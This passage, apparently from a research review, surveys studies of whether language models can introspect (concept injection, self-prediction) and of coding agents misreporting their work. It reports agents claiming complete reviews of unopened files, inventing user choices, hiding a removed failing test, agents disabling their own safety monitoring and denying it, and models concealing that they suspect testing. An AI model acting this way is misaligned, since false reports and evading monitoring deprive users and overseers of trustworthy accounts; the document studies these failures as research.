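DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rates, 39% in one study and 95.5% in the other, can't both describe how openly it reasons in general. The studies used different questions and different criteria for what counts as an acknowledgement. *Lie to Me* also found that the rates depended on which program classified the answers, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

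*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation may leave out one cause and still describe other steps the model used. It may also mention a hint that had no effect. This is a fair criticism of treating the acknowledgement rate as a complete measure of faithfulness. But if the hint changed the answer, an explanation that omits it will mislead someone who wants to know why the model chose C.

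### Predicting its own answers

Even an accurate explanation doesn't show privileged access if an outsider could have given the same one. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access in *Looking Inward* by having models predict their own replies. They asked a model, for instance, what the second character of its reply to a given prompt would be. They trained the model on such questions, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model still predicted its own replies better than the second model predicted them.

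The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour through further training, without giving it new answers to the hypothetical questions. The model predicted its new behaviour more accurately than its old behaviour, so it wasn't just repeating facts it had memorised about itself.

The model may have partly worked out its reply and then read the second character from it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this would be privileged access, because an outsider couldn't work out the reply from the prompt. But a model could do this without representing anything about its own processing, just as someone can predict their answer to a sum by doing the sum. Doing this would also tell the model little about why it gave that reply.

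The result is also limited because the models needed special training and showed the advantage only on simple tasks. The second model may have done worse partly because it was a different kind of model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) therefore tested models without extra training and accounted for how similar they were to one another. It compared what models said about sentences, such as whether they were grammatical, with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model with privileged access should describe its own probabilities better than those of a similar model, but the tested models did not.

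Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best-controlled evidence for self-knowledge. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as flats or refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person had five random weights that determined how much features such as price mattered to them. The training text contained 5,000 example choices but never the weights.

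The models' answers about how much each feature mattered correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. For versions without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common-sense guessing doesn't explain the result. The models also made their choices and their reports in separate conversations, so they couldn't have inferred the weights by rereading their choices.

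The model may instead have learned a description such as "this person cares about price" during training, alongside the habit of choosing that way. If so, it was recalling a fact about its preferences rather than observing a decision as it happened. An outsider who can question the model many times could also estimate the weights from its choices, as the researchers did, so whether the model has privileged access depends on what outsiders are allowed to do.

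Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter definition to deal with this. A process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than any process of equal or lower computational cost available to a third party. They illustrate it with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are:

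probability of token *i* = exp(*sᵢ* / *T*) ÷ Σ exp(*sⱼ* / *T*)

Here *s* is the model's score for a token and *T* is the temperature. At a high temperature, unlikely words appear more often. A model could read its own rambling text and correctly conclude that its temperature was high. Its report would depend on the setting, but another model could draw the same conclusion from the same text.

### Injecting a concept

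Lindsey tried to get around this with concept injection, which changes a model's internal activity without changing the text. A model processes each token through a stack of layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. Concept injection adds another list that represents a particular concept.

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record its activity just before it answers.
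2. Subtract its average activity for the same request about other words. The difference roughly represents bread.
3. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activity and will do so in some trials.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about, while adding the bread pattern to its activity.
5. Ask the same question without adding anything, to measure how often the model raises false alarms.

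The injection itself is simple addition:

new activity = original activity + strength × concept pattern

Lindsey tested whether a range of Claude models could report injected thoughts, using 50 random words. A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought before naming the word, identified the word correctly and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and Opus 4 did similarly well. These figures come from the best layer and injection strength Lindsey found, so the success rate would be lower with arbitrary settings. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported an injected thought, so the false alarm rate is probably below 3%.

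When the model failed, it sometimes denied noticing anything while talking about the injected concept, as when it added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" after an injection of "ocean". Strong injections could make it incoherent. Its descriptions of what an injection felt like may also be made up, since the researchers could verify only that there was an injection and which word it represented.

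Lindsey tested two simpler explanations for the model's yes answers. Injections might make it more likely to answer yes to any question, but they didn't increase its yes answers to unrelated questions. The model might also have answered yes because that let it go on to talk about the injected concept, such as bread. In a version of the experiment where it could talk about any concept after answering no, it still detected 18% of injections.

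Correctly naming the word is weaker evidence than it looks. Lindsey kept adding the pattern while the model answered, which would make the model more likely to write "bread" once it started describing a thought. The model's initial "yes" is harder to explain this way, because the pattern for bread isn't obviously connected to the idea of an injection.

Detection also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the injected concept.

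### Detection that depends on the wording

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance, and stopped before asking about the injection. Any information about the injection therefore had to come from the model's stored activity, rather than from strange words in its earlier reply or an ongoing disturbance.

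At first, the model almost always denied that anything had happened. Its average probability of answering yes was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document that explained how information from earlier activity can reach later computation and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only 0.8% without one.

The document made the model more likely to answer yes, and it also made the model better at distinguishing cases where yes was correct from cases where it wasn't. If the probabilities are treated as hit and false alarm rates, d′, which measures that ability, rose from about 0.1 to about 2.2.

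Other results count against the conclusion that the model could introspect once it understood how. The next table shows balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%.

| Model | What the prompt said about the change | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | A concept added to its activity (true) | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Weights retrained towards a concept (false) | About 52% | 84% |
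| Qwen2.5 72B | A concept added to its activity (true) | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | A concept added to its activity (true) | 75.2% | 37.9% |

With the document, the smaller Qwen model did better when the prompt misdescribed what the researchers had done. It did equally well, at 84%, when the document was meaningless filler and the prompt asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". The document had the opposite effect on Llama. Its accuracy was 37.9%, which means it was about 24 percentage points more likely to say yes when there had been no injection than when there had been one.

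The vague question is also easier to answer without introspection. If an injection makes bread more salient to a model, the model can report this without a separate representation of its own state.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also looked for the answer inside the smaller Qwen model. They converted the activity at each layer into word probabilities, as if the model had to answer at that point. The signal for "yes" was strongest about three layers before the end and then fell sharply. Under the best prompt for this test, activity near the end also carried 1.66 of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected. It identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never "cats" or "bread". This shows that the concept left a trace, but not that the model recognised it as an injection.

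The final drop may occur partly because post-training teaches models to deny having inner states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that when researchers removed internal patterns associated with refusing requests from Gemma 3 27B, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

That change may have made Gemma more willing to report injections without improving its ability to detect them. The second pair of rates corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8. A more reluctant model with the same d′ and a hit rate of 10.8% would raise a false alarm in only about 0.1% of trials, which could easily look like zero.

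Other methods also find information that models leave out of their answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). They found cases where Claude Opus 4.6's activity indicated that it was being tested, although it never said so. A model's failure to mention an internal state is therefore weak evidence that the state is absent.

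### Labels that an outsider can predict

Singh and colleagues argue that evidence of introspection must meet two conditions. The first is privileged access, which means the model must not be able to pass the test using clues in the text. The second is what they call second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations. For example, a model that detects anger in a review represents anger, but to introspect in this sense, it would also have to represent that it was doing so.

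They first examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), who gave a model short sentences describing behaviour, such as someone telling a baby that they loved or hated her, and used the model's recorded activity to sort the sentences into two groups. Ji-An and colleagues then showed the model examples with their group labels and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activity.

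But the groups may have reflected the meaning of the sentences, so a model could have learned the labels by reading. To test this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels that had helped define some of the groups. The new groups still depended on the model's activity but no longer corresponded to right and wrong. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. For groups defined without moral labels, a simple classifier given only the input words did at least as well as the model.

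Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), which measured how strongly a model favoured its own knowledge over a false statement in the prompt. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier just two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the sentence that contained them. It sorted cases into three levels of belief about as accurately as the models, or more so. It classified the strength of Gemma 3 27B's original belief correctly 57% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemma itself.

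These results show that the experiments didn't require privileged access, but they don't show that the models lacked it. The shuffled labels were also a hard test, because a model might have access to meaningful features of its activity without being able to report an arbitrary combination of numbers.

The first condition has a deeper problem. In ordinary use, a model's weights and the text fully determine its activity, so an outsider with a copy of the weights could recompute all of it. A test for privileged access therefore has to limit what the outsider may know or compute, which is why Song and colleagues' definition takes the amount of computation into account. Concept injection largely avoids the problem because nothing in the text reveals the injection.

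### Telling an injection from an odd prompt

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection meets the first condition. They object that every trial with an injection is also unusual, so a model that could detect only that something was odd would score the same as one that could detect changes to its activity.

They separated the two by adding trials with a strange prompt and no injection. Before the usual instructions, the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept and had to mention it in every response. The table shows how often three open models reported an injected thought when their only other option was to report nothing.

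| Model | Nothing changed | Concept injected | Strange prompt, no injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when there was only a strange prompt (third column) as when there was a real injection. The first two columns, which show some detections and no false alarms, therefore give a misleading impression of modest success. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which reproduced Lindsey's pattern more clearly, also mistook strange prompts for injections.

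The researchers then let the models choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and no change. No model reliably told the two kinds of interference apart. On one version of the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B reported an injected thought in 40.2% of trials with an injection and 17.3% of trials with a manipulated prompt. Most of that difference arose because it reported interference of either kind less often when the prompt was manipulated. When it did report interference, it chose "injected thought" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% of the time after a manipulated prompt. The rates also varied greatly between concepts.

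This is good evidence that the open models were not specifically detecting changes to their activity. It is weaker evidence about Claude, which Singh and colleagues couldn't test because outsiders have no access to its activity. In a separate experiment, Lindsey injected an unrelated word into Claude models' activity while they read a sentence. When asked what they were thinking about, the models could often name the word, and they could still copy out the sentence. They evidently didn't confuse the injection with the text, though Lindsey didn't test whether a strange prompt would have fooled them.

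The strange prompt was also visible to the model, so a model that read carefully could have identified it without introspection. Failure may partly reflect poor reading, and a stronger model might pass just by reading better. Singh and colleagues agree that passing wouldn't establish second-order computation. They also note that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them, much as people can remember something vividly and be wrong about its source.

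The second condition is even harder to meet. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers at some layer became unusually large. The rule might be very accurate, but it would not represent the activity as its own. Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether a signal responds to other kinds of abnormal processing, whether the model uses it for other purposes, such as expressing doubt, and whether it still works when something other than an alteration makes the numbers large.

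How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants a warning about tampering could use an accurate alarm even if it followed a crude rule. But there is little reason to expect the same rule to help the model explain why it recommended a particular medicine. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that models can report interventions, and say they have not shown second-order monitoring.

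Other work also favours simpler explanations. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reproduced detection in open models but argue that the models detect an anomaly without identifying its content, and often default to common words when asked to name it. *Introspection or entropy?* tests whether injections also shift answers to unrelated factual questions, and concludes that current open models don't introspect. However, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a test by Godet in which a model detected injections better than chance without having to answer yes or no, so a general tendency to say yes can't explain the result.

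In the review that called the evidence messy, Shiller also repeated several of these experiments on many more models and examined how much models' training to deny mental states affected the results. Shiller starts by assuming that nobody should presume current training produces introspection, so companies with stronger models have to show that theirs are different. That seems reasonable, because only those companies can run the tests.

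### Why detection would not supply a name

The evidence suggests that some models have narrow and unreliable access to their internal states. Their answers can depend on features of their recent internal activity that the text doesn't reveal, such as an injected concept or, in the prefill experiments, a mismatch between the prefilled text and what the model was about to write. There is no good evidence that models can generally observe the causes of their answers. In the addition example, a model gave a false account of a calculation it had just performed correctly.

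Detecting every injected concept would not enable a model to report its own name. An injected concept is a pattern in the model's activity when the question is asked. There is no corresponding pattern for "Opus 5" unless training or the system prompt has supplied the name. Without that, the computation would be the same if Anthropic had called the product something else. Similarly, people cannot learn their blood type by introspection.

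The same applies to much of what a model does as an agent. Its internal activity while it writes a command might show an intention to run a program's tests, but whether the tests pass depends on software outside the model. The result is available to the model only once it enters the context, and the transcript is then better evidence of what happened than any memory of that intention. Deleting that part of the context later normally deletes the stored activity for it too.

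Access to internal activity could help more with questions about the model's state when it made a claim. For example, an agent might be able to report that it had little confidence in a number when writing it down. A transcript wouldn't show this unless the agent had recorded its doubt.

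## Reporting what an agent did

An agent that has just finished a task usually still has the transcript in its context, so it can check whether it ran a program's tests. A false claim to have run them is usually not due to missing evidence, whereas a model that gives the wrong version number for itself may never have had the right one.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as describing work in the final report that the agent's transcript shows it did not do. Applying this definition doesn't require judging the agent's intent or the quality of its work. An agent that fixes a bug but invents a test run has overclaimed. Leaving half of a task undone doesn't count if the agent says so.

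Researchers at Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems, described such claims in April 2025, when they investigated a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. Agents now work for longer without supervision, and people often read only the final report. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring and that one had falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

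### Reviews that skip files

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure overclaiming. In each of its five tasks, an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. Three tasks involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of a cloud infrastructure setup, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. The other two are vetting 240 mathematical proofs and turning a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a work plan.

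The tasks are long but feasible. The tools work, and all the files for a task fit into each proprietary model's context at once. The prompts don't encourage cheating, and they ask the agent to state how it scoped its review.

Smyth and colleagues tested eight proprietary models in their makers' own command-line tools and four open models in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. That gave 1,140 runs.

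A program then checked which files each agent had opened. The rule was lenient, counting a file as opened if a tool result contained even one line unique to that file. Files opened by subagents, helpers to which a main agent can delegate work, also counted. If any files were unopened, a language model compared the agent's report with the list of those files and classified the report as falsely claiming a complete review, failing to mention the gap, or admitting it.

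Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete. In 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files, and in 19.6% it disclosed them. The table's second column covers all of a model's runs, and the last three cover only its incomplete reviews.

| Model | Opened every file | Claimed a complete review | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
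|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
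| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falls into either of the two middle groups. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.6's reports contained by far the fewest explicit false claims, but they usually did not mention the files it had skipped.

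In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports were misleading even though they contained no false statements. GPT-5.6 Terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them. In a run on the same proofs, Claude Opus 5 honestly reported that it had read 74 of the 240 line by line, and described the unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

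Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. This suggests that honest mistakes were not the main cause of the false claims, since such mistakes should be most common in runs that missed only a few files. Some false claims could still be honest mistakes. An agent can see in its transcript which files it opened, but to find out which ones it skipped, it has to compare hundreds of file names with its own commands.

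Each collection also contained one to four planted defects, such as code that stored full payment-card numbers. Agents that opened every file missed 32.4% of the defects, those that left files unopened without mentioning it missed 42.0%, and those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%.

Agents that admitted the gap missed the most defects, at 76.8%, so an honest report was not a sign of better work. But it gives the user a reason to check the remaining files, which a false claim of completeness does not. The tasks themselves may explain part of the difference between these groups, because agents opened every file more often in some tasks than in others, and some defects were harder to find. The link between reading the relevant lines and finding defects is clearer, as agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had seen all those lines and 1.8% of the rest.

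The lenient rule probably misses some false claims. Among runs that opened every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6 Sol told the user it had read all 240 proofs after reading 57% of their lines. OverclaimBench doesn't count that as an overclaim.

Agents can also misreport what they did read. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off a single proof that contained a faulty step. In some runs, the model approved the proof and restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change. It also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that did not. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model described the proof it expected, much as people misremembered the story of the dropped glass pitcher, but this mechanism has not been established.

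OverclaimBench doesn't show how often agents skip files in ordinary work. It has only five tasks, and Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and nested partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the rates in real use could be higher.

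The language model Claude Opus 4.8 made the final classifications. When it judged each incomplete review eight times, it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them, which shows that it was consistent but not that it was accurate. Most of its inconsistent verdicts differed on whether a report had claimed completeness or just failed to mention the gap, so the combined figure for misleading reports is more reliable than the separate figures for each type.

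### When subagents do the reading

A subagent works in its own context and sends back a report, so the main agent has less direct evidence of what happened than if it had done the work itself. In the main test, some agents never delegated, while others did so often. Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of its 100 runs.

To measure the effect, Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models. They told the agents to use subagents in half the runs and forbade it in the other half. The last row of the table is calculated from the paper's counts.

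| Measure | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| All reviews with a misleading report | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Requiring subagents made the reviews more thorough and reduced the total number of misleading reports. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, admissions dropped from 66 to 12. Those reviews may have been the ones most likely to produce misleading reports anyway, so the drop doesn't prove that delegation made agents less honest. Opus 5 had only six incomplete reviews when it used subagents, too few to say much about that model.

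The instruction to work alone also seems to have changed behaviour. Opus 5 never used subagents in the main test, yet it opened every file in only 39 of 100 runs. When told to do all the work itself, it opened every file in 72 of 100. The ranking of models changed too. Sonnet 5's incomplete reviews were more often misleading than Opus 5's in the main test, but less often when Smyth and colleagues forbade subagents. Small differences between models in the earlier table therefore mean little.

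### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied reports that agents had written for real users. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. They took one report from each of 435 sessions and compared its claims with the agent's earlier messages and tool results. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%).

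Yang and colleagues also counted a claim as unfaithful if it went beyond what the records established, such as a statement that a feature works when the agent has tested only part of it. The statement may turn out to be true, but the agent had no adequate basis for making it.

The rate per claim is lower. Yang and colleagues tested an automatic detector on most of these reports, and the results imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims they could settle were unfaithful. The reports averaged nearly six claims each, so about 73% would have contained an unfaithful claim if the errors had been spread at random. The actual share was about half that because the errors clustered, with three or more in 57 reports.

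Yang and colleagues examined 339 other claims to find out what kinds of errors agents make. Users had challenged each claim, and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported.

| Category | Share of claims | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | Says work is complete or effective when the records don't establish it |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Gives a wrong count, action or test result |
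| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Presents a guess about a cause as fact, or states a wrong rule |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Credits real work or a real result to the wrong thing |

The shares total slightly more than 100% because some claims fit several categories. They also overrepresent errors that users could notice, so the mix in the 435 reports may differ. An agent's admission is weak evidence on its own, since a model may agree with a user who objects. Yang and colleagues therefore checked each claim against the records and excluded 56 that they couldn't settle.

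An agent's overstated report of success is often partly true. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

Misattributed evidence is the closest match to a human source error. One agent sent a fix to a live service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had succeeded, but for an older version of the code. Later checks showed that the old version was still running and the new one had not yet started. Another agent said its fix was "already on that PR", meaning a package of changes submitted for review. The project had accepted that package more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix, so the fix wasn't in it.

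Of the 28 claims in this category, 13 credited work to the wrong part of a project and 12 to the wrong version. Only three concerned where information had come from. The resemblance to human memory is also incomplete, because the agent in the first case had the correct source in its context and still reported the wrong one. The health check showed which version it had tested.

Some misreports look more like the errors in the experiments where people remembered performing actions they had only imagined. One agent said it had added an explanatory pop-up in seven places, including on a button. It had written the supporting code for that button but never added the pop-up. We can't tell from the records whether the agent reported the change as done because it had planned it.

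Correcting these errors took users time. After a challenge, users sent an average of 4.3 further messages or groups of messages about the problem, with a median of three. The agents' recorded work on it averaged 12.7 minutes, with a median of 5.6.

### Why the rates differ

Another large study found far lower rates. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports an analysis by Transluce of 8,600 sessions, drawn from SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work. The analysis found severe misrepresentation of success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own, or about 1% overall. The study's most prominent figure, about 2%, covers only the SWE-chat sessions.

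Transluce's rate is lower than Yang and colleagues' 37% mostly because it counts only "severe" cases. When Transluce counted every session in which an agent made its work look more complete or better verified than it was, the SWE-chat rate was 34.7%, close to Yang and colleagues' figure for the same collection. The match is partly luck, because Transluce used a language model to judge whole sessions, while Yang and colleagues judged single reports by hand. Still, two independent methods found the problem in roughly a third of their samples.

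A misrepresentation counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into use. One agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't log in to see the page. This did not count as severe because the agent had written the link itself and the user could check it at a glance.

In a severe case, an agent was supposed to ask a user a series of questions about a project and record the answers. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen calls returned nothing. After each one, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had picked a particular option. It then saved the invented choices in a file, where other agents would treat them as settled. When the user asked where the answers had come from, it replied, "I was effectively making up all the decisions myself".

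The agent's reasoning contained the same false statements as its report, so there is little sign that it recognised them as false. In another of Zhang's examples, by contrast, an agent converting a set of tests wrote in its reasoning that it had removed one that was failing. The agent's summary then listed "Integration Tests Converted", with a tick, and didn't mention the removal. This doesn't establish an intention to deceive, but the agent can't have lacked the information, because it had just written it in its reasoning.

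The rate also depends on who uses the agents and for what. About 5.7% of Transluce's own sessions contained some overselling, roughly a sixth of the SWE-chat rate. The two groups used different models for different tasks, and the study can't separate the effects of model and task. SWE-chat covers only developers who chose to share their logs. Transluce also found it harder to detect false impressions created by omission than explicit false statements, so its figures may be too low.

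OverclaimBench gives the highest figures because it contains only long, tedious reviews. Of all its runs, including the complete ones, 54.6% ended in a misleading report.

### Possible causes

The errors mostly go in one direction. *AgentSWE* (2026) asks coding agents to build or improve other agents, then compares their final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. An agent that was merely careless should sometimes describe finished work as unfinished, so this pattern suggests a bias towards reporting completion.

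The sample is small, and some mistakes went the other way. One agent reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them.

Rewards in training could create such a bias. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores the agent's attempts and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose that a report of completed work earns 1 point if the grader believes it and 0 if the grader catches a false claim, while an honest report of partial work earns *p*. If the grader catches false claims with probability *q*, a false claim earns more on average whenever:

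1 − *q* > *p*

If honest partial work scores 0.5 and the grader catches 20% of false claims, lying about completion scores 0.8 on average. A grader that sees only the final report will often catch few false claims, because a convincing summary doesn't show whether the agent opened the files.

Smyth and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but did not test it. They note that OpenAI blamed o3's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful, and that OpenAI later rewarded honest admissions of failure. Yang and colleagues cite a related case in which a model trained to simulate the results of tool calls learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from an automated judge without making the simulations more accurate. Training can therefore reward claims of success, though this model was not reporting its own work.

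*why do models task game*, an experimental study from August 2026, examines a related behaviour, in which models exploit weaknesses in how a task is scored. Whether DeepSeek V4 Pro did this depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. The last two correspond to *q* and *p* in the formula. But the experiment changed the model's beliefs about a task, not the rewards in its training, and it measured task gaming rather than false reports.

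Training could also produce overclaiming without ever rewarding a false report. If every training task was easy enough for the agent to finish, finishing a task and saying it was finished would always have earned the same reward, and the agent might have learned to aim for either. The difference would appear only later, on tasks where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it. Simpler collections didn't reliably produce overclaims, which fits this explanation and the one based on fooled graders equally well. Smyth and colleagues didn't test this explanation either. Telling the two apart would require control over the training, for example by training copies of one model with graders that see different amounts of the transcript.

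Lost context is a more likely cause when a task is too long for the model's context window. Many agents then use compaction, in which a model-written summary replaces the earlier transcript. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 sets of instructions for writing these summaries and found that most include a request for decisions and next steps. After compaction, the agent can't distinguish a plan that first appeared in the summary from a fact established by a tool result. Confusing the two would be a failure of reality monitoring.

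Researchers have tested how compaction affects what agents do, but these tests did not measure false final reports. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared the next actions agents chose from the same point in a task when given a summary, only the most recent part of the transcript, or the full history. Agents with summaries could lose their place in the task. Missing facts didn't fully explain this, because the agents could look up earlier observations again.

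*T1* (2026) describes training agents for long tasks. During one training campaign, a faulty setting caused 98.3% of attempts at a full summary to fail. The agents repeated work they had already completed, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. They treated finished work as unfinished, which is the reverse of overclaiming. Lost context is also unlikely to explain most of the OverclaimBench results, because the files fitted into the proprietary models' contexts.

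When agents work in groups, one agent can make a false report and another can pass it on to the user. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Their own experiment tested how delegation affects the final report, but not whether the false claims came from the subagents.

*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) checked such claims in a working multi-agent system, where agents announced fixes to one another with the word "PASS". Four of the ten announcements about code failed when the researchers looked for the fix in the code. Because the sample was so small, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. In two of the failures, the named file did not contain the fix. The agent may have changed the wrong file, or changed the right one and named the wrong one in its message.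 In either case, an agent that trusted the announcement might skip its own precautions.

A claim can also become more certain as it passes between agents. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a subagent suggested that a component of an audio program might not be receiving any sound. The main agent told the user that the component produced a stream that "doesn't carry audio data", although the records did not establish that the component was causing the silence.

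## Training and prompting for more accurate reports

Developers can easily tell a model its name. It is harder to make an agent report truthfully what its own transcript shows, because the agent already has that information, so developers can't fix the problem by supplying it.

### Supplying or teaching the name

The simplest way to stop a model from reporting the wrong name is to state the right one in the system prompt. But the model will usually repeat a wrong name in the prompt just as readily, so this is most reliable when the software that selects the model also writes that line.

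Developers can also teach a model its name in training. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes one method, used for a Slovene model called GaMS. Some of the answers collected for its training data gave the wrong identity, such as Qwen, so the developers had a model write those answers again with a short description of GaMS in its context. Correcting the names may not be enough, since OLMo began claiming to be Claude after training on Claude's answers that never mentioned a name.

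The developers of Apertus 1.5, an open model, used no dedicated identity examples, although their training data mentioned the name Apertus. When they tested the model by hand, it named another provider in some languages, which their benchmarks had missed. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) suggests that the wrong names came from AI-written text in the pretraining data.

Identity training may not carry over to other languages, as with Tencent's hy3-preview, or to the next model, as with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. There is less evidence about long conversations. Krishna and Jain pressed models for only a few turns, but that was enough to get many of them to make false claims about their origin, most often that they came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

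Later training can also make a model's reports about its identity less reliable. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied models trained on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code, which can make a model misbehave more widely. Most of the retrained models named their true developer less reliably and described themselves in more varied ways. GPT-4.1 seemed unaffected by the insecure code until the researchers added the instruction "Respond in Python string". A company that retrains a model should therefore test again whether it identifies itself correctly, including in the formats customers will use.

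### Rewarding an admission of failure

To address o3's false claims about its actions, OpenAI trained later models on tasks they couldn't complete and rewarded them for admitting it. Any claim of success on such a task is false, so the grader can catch it. The training therefore raises both the reward for honesty and the chance of catching a false claim, which together determine whether a model gets more reward for overclaiming than for being honest.

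OpenAI's *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese version of its GPT-5 announcement, gives an example from before and after the change. A user asked the model to switch on a Wi-Fi radio and report when it was on. Before the change, the model noted in its reasoning that the necessary module didn't exist and that it should explain this, but then told the user the radio was on. After the change, it checked for the device, found it missing, and said it couldn't switch on the radio.

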